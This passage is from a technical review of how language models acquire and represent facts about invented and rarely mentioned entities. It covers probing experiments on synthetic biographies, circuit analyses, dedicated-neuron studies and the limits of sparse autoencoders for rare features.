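Here *p* is the share of links in the original texts, and *C* is the additional share that the model can eventually learn. The additional links fall into groups. Group *k* contains a share μₖ of them, and *a*ₖ is the chance that one new text states a given link in that group.

Suppose three equally large groups have chances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The model has then learned 25% of the additional links after 10 new texts, 58% after 100, 88% after 1,000 and almost all of them after 10,000. Each of the first two tenfold increases in texts adds about 30 points, so accuracy grows almost in a straight line against the logarithm of *t* before it levels off.

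The calculation assumes that the model learns a link as soon as one text states it, so accuracy keeps rising because new texts state more links, not because the model needs to see each link in more wordings. The steady improvement up to 455 million tokens is therefore not evidence that a model needs hundreds of paraphrases to learn a single fact, such as Anya's birthplace.

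## Finding an entity's attributes in the model's internal state

To find out why varied biographies made facts much easier to extract, Allen-Zhu and Li trained two kinds of probe. One predicts a person's attributes at six points in the biography, and the other predicts them from the name alone.

### Reading attributes along a biography

The position-based probe works as follows:

1. The researchers run a biography through the pretrained model, whose layers stay fixed.
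2. They mark six positions, each the last token before one of the attributes. In "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms", this is the word "at".
3. At each position, they take the hidden state from the last layer.
4. A linear classifier turns this vector into one score for each possible value of the attribute, and the highest score is the prediction.

Each attribute has its own classifier, which has to work at all six positions. The researchers trained the classifiers on half of the 100,000 people and kept the other half for testing.

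The table below shows how often the probe correctly predicted the first token of the employer's name. In every version shown, the facts come in the same order for everyone. Guessing would score 1.5%.

| Texts per person | Before birth city | Before university | Before major | Before employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 99.5% |
| One, with full names | 53.1% | 52.5% | 55.5% | 99.3% |
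| Two wordings | 3.8% | 8.4% | 34.6% | 99.3% |
| Two wordings, with full names | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |

With five wordings in random order, accuracy was 99.9% at the first marked position, before the text had stated any of the attributes.

These results support the earlier explanation that a model trained on one text links the employer to the facts before it, not to the name. Birthday and birth city alone are usually enough to identify a person. They have 13.4 million possible combinations, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people share both with someone else. In the row for two wordings, the employer becomes easier to read from the model's internal state as the text states more facts.

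The first row doesn't quite fit this account. By the position before the major, the text has given the birthday, birth city and university, yet the probe still scores only 2.4%. The model may need the major as well, or it may work out the employer only when the sentence needs one. Allen-Zhu and Li observed a similar effect with birthdays, which could become easier to read after a phrase such as "was born on". A low score therefore means that the probe can't read the employer at that position, but the model may still link the name to the employer.

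Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the links between facts more directly. They grouped the six sentences into three pairs and shuffled the pairs but kept the order within each pair, so the birthday always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city. The probe predicted the second fact of a pair much better once the text had stated the first. More varied texts weakened this dependence but did not remove it.

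Scores for texts in random order need some correction, because the employer is sometimes the next fact, and a model that has memorised the texts can then predict it almost every time. With one shuffled text per person, the probe predicted 21.4% of employers at the first marked position, far more than with the fixed order. The employer came next in one-sixth of these texts, which accounts for nearly 17 points. For the other people, the score is only about 6%.

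### Reading attributes from a name alone

The input to the query-based probe is only the person's full name, such as "Anya Briar Forger", between a start token and an end token, with the rest of the biography removed. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the last layer's hidden state at the end token.

Across the versions of the biographies, accuracy on this probe closely followed accuracy on questions about held-out people, and the same was true of the BERT-style model described earlier. If pretraining has not linked the name to the employer, the classifier and the fine-tuned model both lack the information they need.

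The two tests are similar, which makes their agreement less surprising. Both start from the same pretrained model, provide only a name, and train a limited number of new parameters. The main difference is that one selects an answer from a list and the other writes it. The agreement is good evidence that the models didn't fail the questions merely because they had trouble writing the answers, but it is weaker as independent evidence of how they store facts.

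Allen-Zhu and Li also tried to strengthen the position-based probe by adding a small trainable update to the model's attention layers. This did not significantly improve the poor results, so the probe's simplicity probably did not cause them.

### What the probe itself contributes

Both probes change the model's embedding table by training a low-rank update to it along with the classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li added this update because the probe's task and input differ from those in pretraining. For the query-based probe, the update has rank 16 and about 816,000 parameters, roughly four times as many as the classifier for the 263 employers. Raising the rank to 64 made little difference.

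The update is large enough to memorise the employers of many people in the probe's training data, but that would not help with people left out of the data. A more serious concern is that each attribute has its own update, so the one for employers can change the name's vectors to work like a request for an employer. The probe would then show what the fixed layers can retrieve when prompted, which is not necessarily what they compute whenever Anya's name appears.

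A common way to check how much a probe has learned by itself is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The difference between the two results is called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

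In their experiments on parts of speech, linear probes had higher selectivity than more complex ones with similar accuracy.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a control for one task, tracking whether a count was odd or even, where guessing would score 50%. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the best strategy for predicting them is to memorise the labels of known words and guess the most common label for new ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels was substantially lower when the probe read an untrained model instead of a trained one. A score on random labels therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

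Testing a probe on names left out of its training is more informative when the people are invented. Employers in bioS are random labels, so if a probe predicts the employers of people it was not trained on, the information must come from the model.

It is also useful to test the probe on invented people who appeared in neither the biographies nor the probe's training data. The probe will still output an employer for each one, but its accuracy should be no better than chance. A higher score would suggest a leak, such as names that were chosen based on the employer.

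### Whether the model uses the information

Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that information is present. The model might not use it when it answers a question. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

For example, they could ask where another person worked and replace the hidden state at the end of that person's name with the state from the end of Anya's name. If the model then answers "Meta Platforms", the state it computed for her name affects its answer. The experiment on invented capitals described earlier used a similar replacement at the token before the answer, and the model then gave nearly all the capitals it had previously missed.

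Researchers can also remove the direction that a probe has found. If the model's answer stays the same, the model may still be using the information, because other directions can contain it. *Refit the Probe* states in its full title that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". Training a new probe after the removal shows whether the attribute is still readable.

None of these tests would show that Anya has a dedicated feature, because the probe uses the same direction for everyone who works at Meta Platforms.

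### One linear map for a whole relation

Unlike a probe, a linear relational map approximates how the model itself gets from a subject to an object, such as from France to Paris. For the relation "capital of", it has the form

**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

Here **s** is an earlier layer's hidden state at the end of the subject's name, and **o** is the later hidden state from which the model predicts the object. The matrix *W* and the vector **b** are the same for every country. Researchers estimate them from a few examples by measuring how small changes in **s** affect **o**. If the map also works for other countries, the model's computation for this relation is close to linear.

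A researcher can evaluate the map by using it in reverse. The researcher calculates how to change the hidden state for France so that the answer should become Rome, makes that change, and checks whether the model answers Rome. The share of successful changes is called causality. It is a stricter test than probe accuracy because the model's answer has to change.

In experiments with real facts, causality was strongly related to how often subjects and objects appear together in the training text. The table below shows the average number of co-occurrences at which relations reached a mean causality above 0.9.

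| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The counts were possible because these models' training data is public. For OLMo, researchers could also count only the text that a saved version had processed. The relationship was much the same after 41 billion tokens as at the end of training. A model can therefore have a linear map for the pairs early in training if they have appeared often enough in the text it has processed, even though it is worse at other tasks than the final model.

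These thresholds apply to relations, not to individual facts. Suppose a relation has 20 pairs, one with 38,000 co-occurrences and 19 with 100 each. The mean is 1,995, close to the threshold for OLMo-7B, although 19 of the 20 pairs are far below it. Some relations had linear maps at lower counts, so reaching the threshold isn't necessary.

A co-occurrence also isn't always an exposure, since a text can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. Counts for real facts have the confounds described earlier, such as more varied wording for frequent pairs. The figure of 1,998 therefore doesn't mean that a model needs about 2,000 exposures to Anya's employer before a linear probe can read it. About 540 exposures were enough in the bioS model trained on five shuffled wordings, though that model was much smaller and trained only on biographies.

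Invented entities would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could give every pair in a relation the same exposure count, assign different counts to different relations, and estimate a map for each. The relations would need the same number of possible answers, since the results for employers and birthdays might otherwise differ for reasons unrelated to exposure.

### Circuits for newly learned people

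Probes and linear maps describe the information in hidden states. A circuit is a part of the network that produces an answer, made up of selected attention heads and feed-forward layers and the connections between them. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed such circuits while pretrained models learned facts about new people.

The training data describes 50,000 people. About 40,000 are invented, and the rest are real celebrities with invented attributes. Each person has between 1 and 27 biographies, with few people near the top of that range. The 133,408 biographies contain about 10 million tokens in total. They are written from 50 templates per attribute, with the sentences in random order.

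Ou and colleagues divided the people into three groups by number of biographies. Training went through the data several times, so the exposure counts are much higher than the biography counts. The table below lists the exposure counts at the end of training.

| Model | Passes | 1 biography | 2–5 biographies | 6–27 biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 25 | 25 | 50–125 | 150–675 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 15 | 30–75 | 90–405 |
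| TinyLlama | 10 | 10 | 20–50 | 60–270 |
| Phi-1.5 | 7 | 7 | 14–35 | 42–189 |

People with more biographies also have more wordings, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of count and variety.

To find a circuit, Ou and colleagues compared a prompt such as "Anya Briar Forger works for the company of" with the same prompt about someone else. They then gave each connection *e*, from component *u* to component *v*, the score

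*S*(*e*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) × (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*L*(*z*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*z* − *z*′)) / ∂*z*ᵥ

The first factor is the change in the output of *u* when the name changes. The second estimates how strongly such a change affects the loss *L* through *v*, averaged over *m* = 5 steps between the two prompts, whose token vectors are *z* and *z*′. The researchers kept the highest-scoring connections, enough to preserve more than 70% of the full model's performance. They kept 8,000 of 32,491 connections for GPT-2 Small and 50,000 of 886,597 for Phi-1.5.

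Each circuit is based on 300 examples from a group of people, so it shows how the model recalls an attribute for that group rather than for Anya alone. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's ten most probable next tokens, a much easier test than producing the full employer name.

Circuits performed better for people with more biographies. To find out why, the researchers tested each group's circuit on the other groups in the two GPT-2 models. The circuit from people with one biography did about as well on the most frequent people as those people's own circuit did, but the circuit from the most frequent people did poorly on people with one biography. Performance therefore depended much more on which group was tested than on which group the circuit came from.

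This suggests that the model uses much the same connections to recall facts about rare and frequent people, and that the difference lies in how well it has stored each person's facts. It supports the earlier division between learning how to recall facts, which is shared across people, and learning the facts about each person. The support is indirect because these models were already pretrained, and because a circuit with a quarter of all connections could include many that matter little.

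### How the circuits change during training

Ou and colleagues measured how evenly importance was spread over a circuit's connections. If *P*(*e*) is the share of the total importance that belongs to connection *e*, the circuit's entropy is

*H* = −Σ *P*(*e*) log *P*(*e*)

It falls as a few connections become more important than the rest. In all four models, it fell quickly at first and more slowly after a turning point. The turning point came after 7 passes in GPT-2 Small (about 19 exposures for an average person), 4 in GPT-2 Medium (about 11), and 1 in both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 (about 3).

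The larger models trained with smaller batches, so one pass included more parameter updates. A batch for GPT-2 Medium contained half as many tokens as one for GPT-2 Small, and a batch for Phi-1.5 an eighth as many. If one unit is the number of updates in one pass of GPT-2 Small, the four turning points came after about 7, 8, 4 and 8 units. Differences in batch size may therefore explain most of the gap between larger and smaller models in how many exposures they needed to form a circuit.

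Before the turning point, the middle and later layers of the GPT-2 models developed attention heads that move information from the name to the end of the prompt. After that point, the set of connections changed little, but performance kept improving. Ou and colleagues infer that the model first learns to extract attributes and then stores more information about each person in the lower layers.

Researchers tested how much the connections in GPT-2 Small matter by taking circuits from different stages of training and applying them to the model throughout training. Circuits from after the turning point eventually performed 54% better on average than those from before it. But all the circuits improved only after the model passed the turning point, so the right connections alone were not enough to improve performance.

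The models also learned invented attributes more quickly for real celebrities, whose names they already knew, than for invented people. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for updated facts about real entities. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned the new information was how often the entity had appeared in the original pretraining, and models improved little or not at all on rare entities. Models may therefore need more exposures to learn a fact about Anya than the same fact about a familiar person.

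### Separate circuits for individual concepts

Ou and colleagues looked for circuits shared by groups, while Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, looked for a circuit for each concept. They replaced the names of 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog", with invented ones, so the model had to learn, for example, that something with an unfamiliar name has four legs. They then trained the model on biographies to see what it would forget.

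A circuit is denser when it contains more of the possible connections between its components. Across 500 of the concepts, GPT-2 Large tended to improve more on those with denser circuits, as measured by the change in the score it gave the correct answers. The rank correlation was 0.45, compared with almost zero for random circuits. In three other models, the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.40. Denser circuits were also associated with more forgetting later, with a correlation of 0.46 in GPT-2 Large.

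The circuits in GPT-2 Large changed most in the first 1.5 passes and stabilised after about five. Yao and colleagues don't divide the concepts by exposure count, so we can't tell from these figures how many exposures a circuit requires. The correlations are also too weak to predict reliably whether the model has learned a particular concept.

When GPT-2 Large learned a concept together with 100 similar ones, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 57.5%, compared with 75.9% when the other concepts were the least similar. Circuits for similar concepts shared more connections, which may explain the interference. The researchers extracted the circuits one concept at a time, but a connection in the circuit for one invented concept can also be part of the circuits for many others.

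## Looking for a single feature dedicated to an entity

Probes and circuits rely on directions and connections that many entities share, so they cannot show whether the model has a feature for Anya alone. A literature search found no study that varies the exposure counts of invented entities and then looks for dedicated features, so there is no exposure threshold to report.

### What would count as a dedicated feature

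A direction in the hidden states is dedicated to Anya if it is active whenever a text mentions her, whether the text is a news report or a biography.

A dedicated feature should also be inactive for similar names. A direction that activates for every Forger in bioS is still inactive for 99.9% of people, so the comparison names have to include other Forgers and other people called Anya.

Finally, removing the direction should impair the model's answers about Anya and nobody else. The researcher subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along the direction and asks the questions again. The researcher must do this for questions about everyone, because changing only the states at Anya's name would mostly impair answers about her, whatever the direction was.

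Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, ran the closest published test, using 200 well-known real entities. They looked for single neurons in the feed-forward layers instead of directions in general. For each entity, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. After standardising the activations, they ranked the neurons by

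*S* = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation of activation)

This score is high for a neuron that responds strongly and about equally to all the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

The researchers then reversed the sign of the neuron's activation and amplified it. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, the model's score on facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

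In another experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the X an average entity's hidden state, and activated the named entity's neuron. The right answer was among the five most probable next tokens for 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling.

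This is good evidence that one model has something close to a dedicated neuron for many famous entities. The effects were weaker in the other model families, and Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which makes success more likely. Reversing a neuron's sign is also a stronger intervention than removing it.

Some of the neurons don't meet the requirement about similar names. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. All four entities passed the first test. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers read the activations at that word.

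Less famous people may not have such neurons. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, too few to reserve one for every person in a web corpus. But a dedicated feature can also be a direction in the hidden states. Hidden states can represent more features this way than they have dimensions, if the directions overlap only slightly and few are active at once.

### Why a model can manage without one

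Suppose an invented person is a Danish chemist born in 1951. The model could represent her with three features that it also uses for other people: one for chemists, one for Danes and one for people born in 1951. If nobody else fits all three, the combination identifies her, although none of the features is specific to her. Answering a question about her profession requires only the chemist feature.

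Sharing features in this way takes far fewer directions. In bioS, the model would need 1,103 directions to have one for each birth city, university, major and employer, and for each day, month and year of birth. These are enough to answer all six questions about any of the 100,000 people, since the employer determines the work city. Dedicated features would take 100,000 directions, and the model would still have to link each one to the right attributes.

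The model needs to store something specific to Anya, because her name has to activate the right combination of features. But this information can be spread over many parameters that also help process other names, and the resulting hidden state may contain only shared features.

Experiments with small artificial networks suggest that good performance doesn't require dedicated units. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a compressed input. Some networks had many neurons that each responded to a single feature and others had few, but all reached the same loss.

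When some features were rarer than others, the number of single-feature neurons kept rising long after the loss levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues attribute this to rare features, which take a long time to learn and barely affect the loss. If language models behave similarly, a dedicated feature for Anya might appear well after the model can answer questions about her, or never.

### What a sparse autoencoder rewards

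A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state **x** by a sum of dictionary directions **d**ⱼ, each multiplied by the activation *z*ⱼ of its unit:

**x̂** = **b** + Σⱼ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ

The vector **b** is the same for every token. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, so that only a few units are active for any token, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

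The formula shows why frequent features get units first. Suppose the existing units leave an error of length *a* in one direction at the end of Anya's name. A new unit for that direction, with activation *z*, reduces the squared error from *a*² to (*a* − *z*)² and adds λ*z* to the penalty. The best activation is *a* − λ/2, which lowers the loss on that token by (*a* − λ/2)². If her name ends at a fraction *f* of all tokens, the average loss falls by

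*f* × (*a* − λ/2)²

The benefit of a unit is therefore its firing frequency times the error it removes, less the penalty. A unit for a feature that occurs once per 10,000 tokens has 10,000 times the benefit of one for an equally large feature that occurs once per 100 million. An autoencoder with a limited number of units does better if it uses them for common features. The error *a* may also be small for Anya if shared units already account for most of her hidden state.

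Rare features are also slower to learn. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, show that the average update to a unit's direction is proportional to how often the unit is active. With plain gradient descent, a feature that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to learn. Adam, the optimiser used to train many autoencoders, reduces this slowdown, but in a simplified analysis the rarer feature still takes at least 10 times as long.

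The absence of a unit for Anya may therefore reflect the autoencoder's size, data or training time instead of the model. The autoencoder may also have a unit for an entity that has no dedicated feature in the model. Suppose the model represents the Danish chemist only through three shared features at right angles, each with an activation of 1. Using three units incurs a penalty of 3λ. A single unit for the combined direction needs an activation of √3, so its penalty is about 1.73λ. Training may therefore create a unit for her if she appears often enough in the autoencoder's data.

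Removing the direction from the hidden states for every person would reveal this. It would remove a third of the chemist feature for other chemists, so the model's answers about them should also get worse.

### Rare concepts and dictionary size

In three autoencoders trained in 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whether a concept had its own unit depended closely on how often the concept occurred. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, and the larger ones had units for rarer cities, animals, foods and chemical elements. A concept had an even chance of having its own unit when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of active units. Only about 12 million units in the largest autoencoder were ever active, so a concept had to occur roughly once per 12 million tokens to have that chance.

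Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had units for only about 60% of them. This is direct evidence that a model can learn about an entity for which the autoencoder has no unit. The experiment could not separate frequency in the model's training data from frequency in the autoencoder's data, because the two datasets were so similar.

An entity mentioned 1,000 times in a training corpus of 100 billion tokens appears once per 100 million tokens, so a random sample of 1 billion tokens for the autoencoder contains about 10 mentions. By the rule above, the autoencoder would need around 100 million active units for the entity to have an even chance of getting one. A search with an ordinary dictionary would almost certainly find no feature dedicated to the entity, whatever the model had learned from the 1,000 mentions.

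Changing the autoencoder's training data takes less compute than making it so large. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens of physics text and retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from a general web corpus. They fine-tuned an existing autoencoder with 16,384 units on this text. Its units covered a much higher share of rare physics words than those of an autoencoder fine-tuned on the whole corpus. They also tested a training objective that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples, which helped the autoencoder cover rare concepts but reduced its precision somewhat.

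### Tests with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features that an autoencoder should find in a real language model. Researchers can avoid this problem by building artificial hidden states from directions they choose.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example. The most common feature appeared in about 1 of every 16 examples and the rarest in about 1 of every 300,000. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 units. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations per example, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

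Sparse autoencoders can miss features even when all the features are equally frequent. In that setting, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution if they are extremely sparse, their directions satisfy a condition on overlap, and there are enough units, although training may not find that solution.

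*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It has a few common features and many rare ones. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is active. For example, "golden retriever" requires "dog".

Vafaii and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 units on this benchmark, enough for one unit per feature. The table shows how well the units detected the rarest quarter of the features. The F1 score combines the share of a feature's occurrences that a unit detects with the share of the unit's activations that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

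| Autoencoder | How it limits activity | F1 on the rarest quarter | Units that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each unit | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest activations across a batch | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, but the first units must also work without the rest | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks units one at a time and subtracts each contribution | 0.82 | 2 |

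Half of the JumpReLU units never fired, so a dictionary can cover much less than its size suggests. Restarting inactive units and adjusting other settings substantially improved the results. The paper's own method, which compensates for the slow learning of rare features, scored higher than every type in the table.

The best type also depends on dictionary size. With only 4,096 units for the same 16,384 features, Matching Pursuit recovered feature directions less accurately than the other three. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it could improve its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the features. An autoencoder for a real language model probably has fewer units than the model has features, so the high score in the table may not carry over.

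Finding the features in these benchmarks is also much easier than finding a rare entity. The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench appears in about 1 of every 2,000 examples, or about 100,000 times in a training run of 200 million. The entity with 1,000 mentions in 100 billion tokens is 50,000 times rarer. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a test bed in which researchers can make the feature frequencies more or less uneven while keeping the same directions. Extending such a test to much lower frequencies would show where each type of autoencoder stops finding features.

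Results from real models also need a comparison with chance. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some components held at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automatic test of how interpretable their units are, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether changing units edits the model's answers as intended, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. A unit that seems to represent Anya is therefore weak evidence of a dedicated feature until it passes tests that a random dictionary fails.

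### A protocol for invented entities

A study of dedicated features could begin with the kind of exposure groups described earlier, such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 exposures per person. Each person gives one yes-or-no result, so a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 people per group, or 672 in all. The rest of the protocol could run as follows:

1. Stop training the model and write 2,000 new passages that mention each person. The passages should have the same format for every group and state none of the person's attributes, which would otherwise enter the hidden state from the text. They do not count as exposures, because the model's parameters no longer change.
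2. Mix the hidden states at the ends of these names with those from ordinary text, up to a total of 200 million. Each name then accounts for one token in 100,000, whatever its exposure count in the model's training.
3. Train autoencoders with 32,768, 131,072 and 524,288 units, using at least three random seeds for each size. The rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that about 100,000 active units are needed at this frequency, so the sizes cover both sides of the expected limit.
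4. Use half of the passages to choose the unit that best separates each person from everyone else. Test it on the other half, with people who share a name or an attribute as the hardest comparisons.
5. Remove the unit's direction from all hidden states and ask the model about the person and about those comparison people. As a control, repeat this with another person's direction.

The equal frequencies in step 2 separate what the model has learned from what the autoencoder had the chance to learn. But they also mean that the autoencoder processes each name with zero exposures 2,000 times, and it may give those people units simply because their names are unusual combinations of tokens. Suppose 30% of the people with zero exposures have a unit that passes step 4, compared with 35% of those with 64 exposures. The 5-point difference would be well within its margin of error of about 13 points,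 so the experiment would provide no evidence that exposure created dedicated features.

Several seeds are necessary because autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds often learn substantially different features, according to earlier work cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own experiments on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the units in an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens closely matched units in one trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token run, so a good reconstruction score would not show that the data was sufficient.

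Data selection also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The diverse samples often made units easier to interpret but worsened reconstruction. The researchers did not test whether either method finds more of the rare entities, so including each name equally often is safer here.

A positive control would measure how often the autoencoders miss a feature that exists. The researcher could invent another group of people with zero exposures and add a different random direction to the hidden state at each person's name. If the autoencoders recover only 40% of these directions, a low count of dedicated units among the other people is weak evidence that the model lacks dedicated features for them.

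A difference of means provides a comparison that does not depend on an autoencoder. The researcher averages the hidden states at the end of Anya's name over many passages and subtracts the average for other people:

**v** = mean(**h** for Anya) − mean(**h** for comparison people)

This always gives some direction, even for a name that was not in the training data, and that direction includes attributes Anya shares with other people. To remove these, the researcher can use everyone else's states to estimate the average contribution of each first name, surname, birth city, employer and so on, then subtract the contributions of Anya's names and attributes from her average state. The remainder is specific to her, apart from noise and the effects of particular combinations of names or attributes. If this remainder is larger for people with more exposures, and removing it impairs answers only about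 the person concerned, the model has probably learned a dedicated direction, even if the autoencoders have failed to learn a unit for it.

The remainder could still reflect how familiar a name is. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), small models trained from scratch to compare entities relied first on how frequent the entities were, then on their position, and finally on the correct method. Their reliance on frequency peaked at step 200 and was weaker when the entities' frequencies were more even. A model may therefore have a direction for familiar names in general, which would separate Anya from people with zero exposures without identifying her. Comparing her with people who have the same exposure count rules out this explanation.

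## Applying the results to real, rarely mentioned entities

Suppose a corpus of 10 trillion tokens mentions a real person 50 times. The power law that Gu and colleagues measured with invented people gives a rough idea of whether a model will learn about her. Extended to 70 billion parameters, it predicts that a model needs one mention per 140 billion tokens, or about 70 mentions in this corpus. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1,000. Her 50 mentions are therefore slightly too few for the larger model and far too few for the smaller one.

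This prediction assumes that each mention of her is like a biography from the experiment, giving her full name and plainly stating several facts. Real mentions differ from this, mostly in ways that should raise the threshold.

### How real mentions differ

Few mentions of a real entity state the fact in question. If a corpus mentions a person 50 times, and 30 mentions give her profession and 5 give her birthplace, the model gets only 5 exposures to the birthplace. It therefore needs the most mentions of an entity to learn the facts that writers seldom include. The 50 mentions may also come from only three documents, and several mentions in one training sequence contribute to the same parameter update.

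Pronouns and aliases should raise the threshold too. If a text says "she was born in Aarhus", the model has to connect "she" to a name earlier in the text, and it can't if the training sequence starts after the name. Counting only full names has the opposite effect, because it misses real exposures and so makes the threshold look lower than it is. The Wikipedia corpus of Gottesman and colleagues contains 400 million mentions of entities. Hyperlinks and software that recognises names account for at most 318 million, so at least a fifth came only from software that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to.

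The threshold is also higher for a person who shares a name with someone else, because texts about the namesake make it harder for the model to learn facts about that person but still count as mentions in a search by name.

A model can guess some facts, such as the nationality of someone with a Danish name, which makes the threshold look lower than it is. The threshold may also really be lower for real entities, because a web corpus describes famous people in many wordings. In bioS, describing some people in many wordings helped the model answer questions about everyone else.

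Uneven spacing can raise or lower the threshold. If 50 mentions fall at random points in the training run, the longest gap between them averages about 9% of the run, over four times the average gap. A cluster of mentions near the end should help, while an early cluster leaves more time for forgetting. Chang and colleagues estimate how long a 7-billion-parameter model takes to lose what it gained from a mention, and in the corpus of 10 trillion tokens, even the average gap is about twice that long. If they are right, the timing of her mentions could matter as much as their number.

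### Frequency and learning in Wikipedia

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. They also found that giving models retrieved documents made their performance depend less on that support. Later researchers trained their own models on Wikipedia so they could count entity mentions more precisely.

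Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters for one to six passes over 3.6 billion tokens. They recorded which entities appeared at each training step and tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Accuracy reached 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but was only 7.4% overall. Accuracy depended more on how many training sequences mention both the subject and the answer than on how many mention either one, which fits the distinction between mentions and exposures.

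Frequency did not fully explain which facts the model learned. The researchers tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted how often each fact had appeared since the previous test. The model learned 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 appearances and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000. The 8% figure is weak evidence that a few exposures are enough, because a fact that was rare in one interval may have appeared many times in earlier ones.

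The model also learned facts for different relations at different times. It learned the largest share of facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and the largest share about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

Gottesman and colleagues calculated how often a text names both the subject and the answer explicitly, rather than using pronouns or aliases. For facts with more than 1,000 appearances, this share was clearly higher when the model answered correctly. The difference was slight between 10 and 1,000 appearances and absent below 10, where every text named both. Pronouns and aliases therefore probably require only a minor correction for someone with 50 mentions. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers suggest replacing implicit mentions with names to test the effect directly.

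They also found that a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", more easily overrode facts whose subject and answer had rarely appeared together. So even when a model can recall a fact about a rarely mentioned person, a false statement in the prompt may override it more easily than it would a fact about a famous person.

### A curve for real facts

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy grows with a fact's frequency in the training data. They trained eight models of four designs, with 172 million to 432 million parameters, for one pass over about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a mention of a fact whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence, under any known alias. To test a model, they turned each possible answer into a full statement and took the statement to which the model assigned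 the highest probability as its answer.

They modelled the probability of a correct answer after *x* mentions as

*F*(*x*) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α

where a higher α means that the model learns more from each mention. The values of α ranged from 0.084 for a GPT-2 design with 209 million parameters to 0.120 for a Llama design with 360 million. The curve gives 12% accuracy at zero mentions, and between 37% and 45% at 50.

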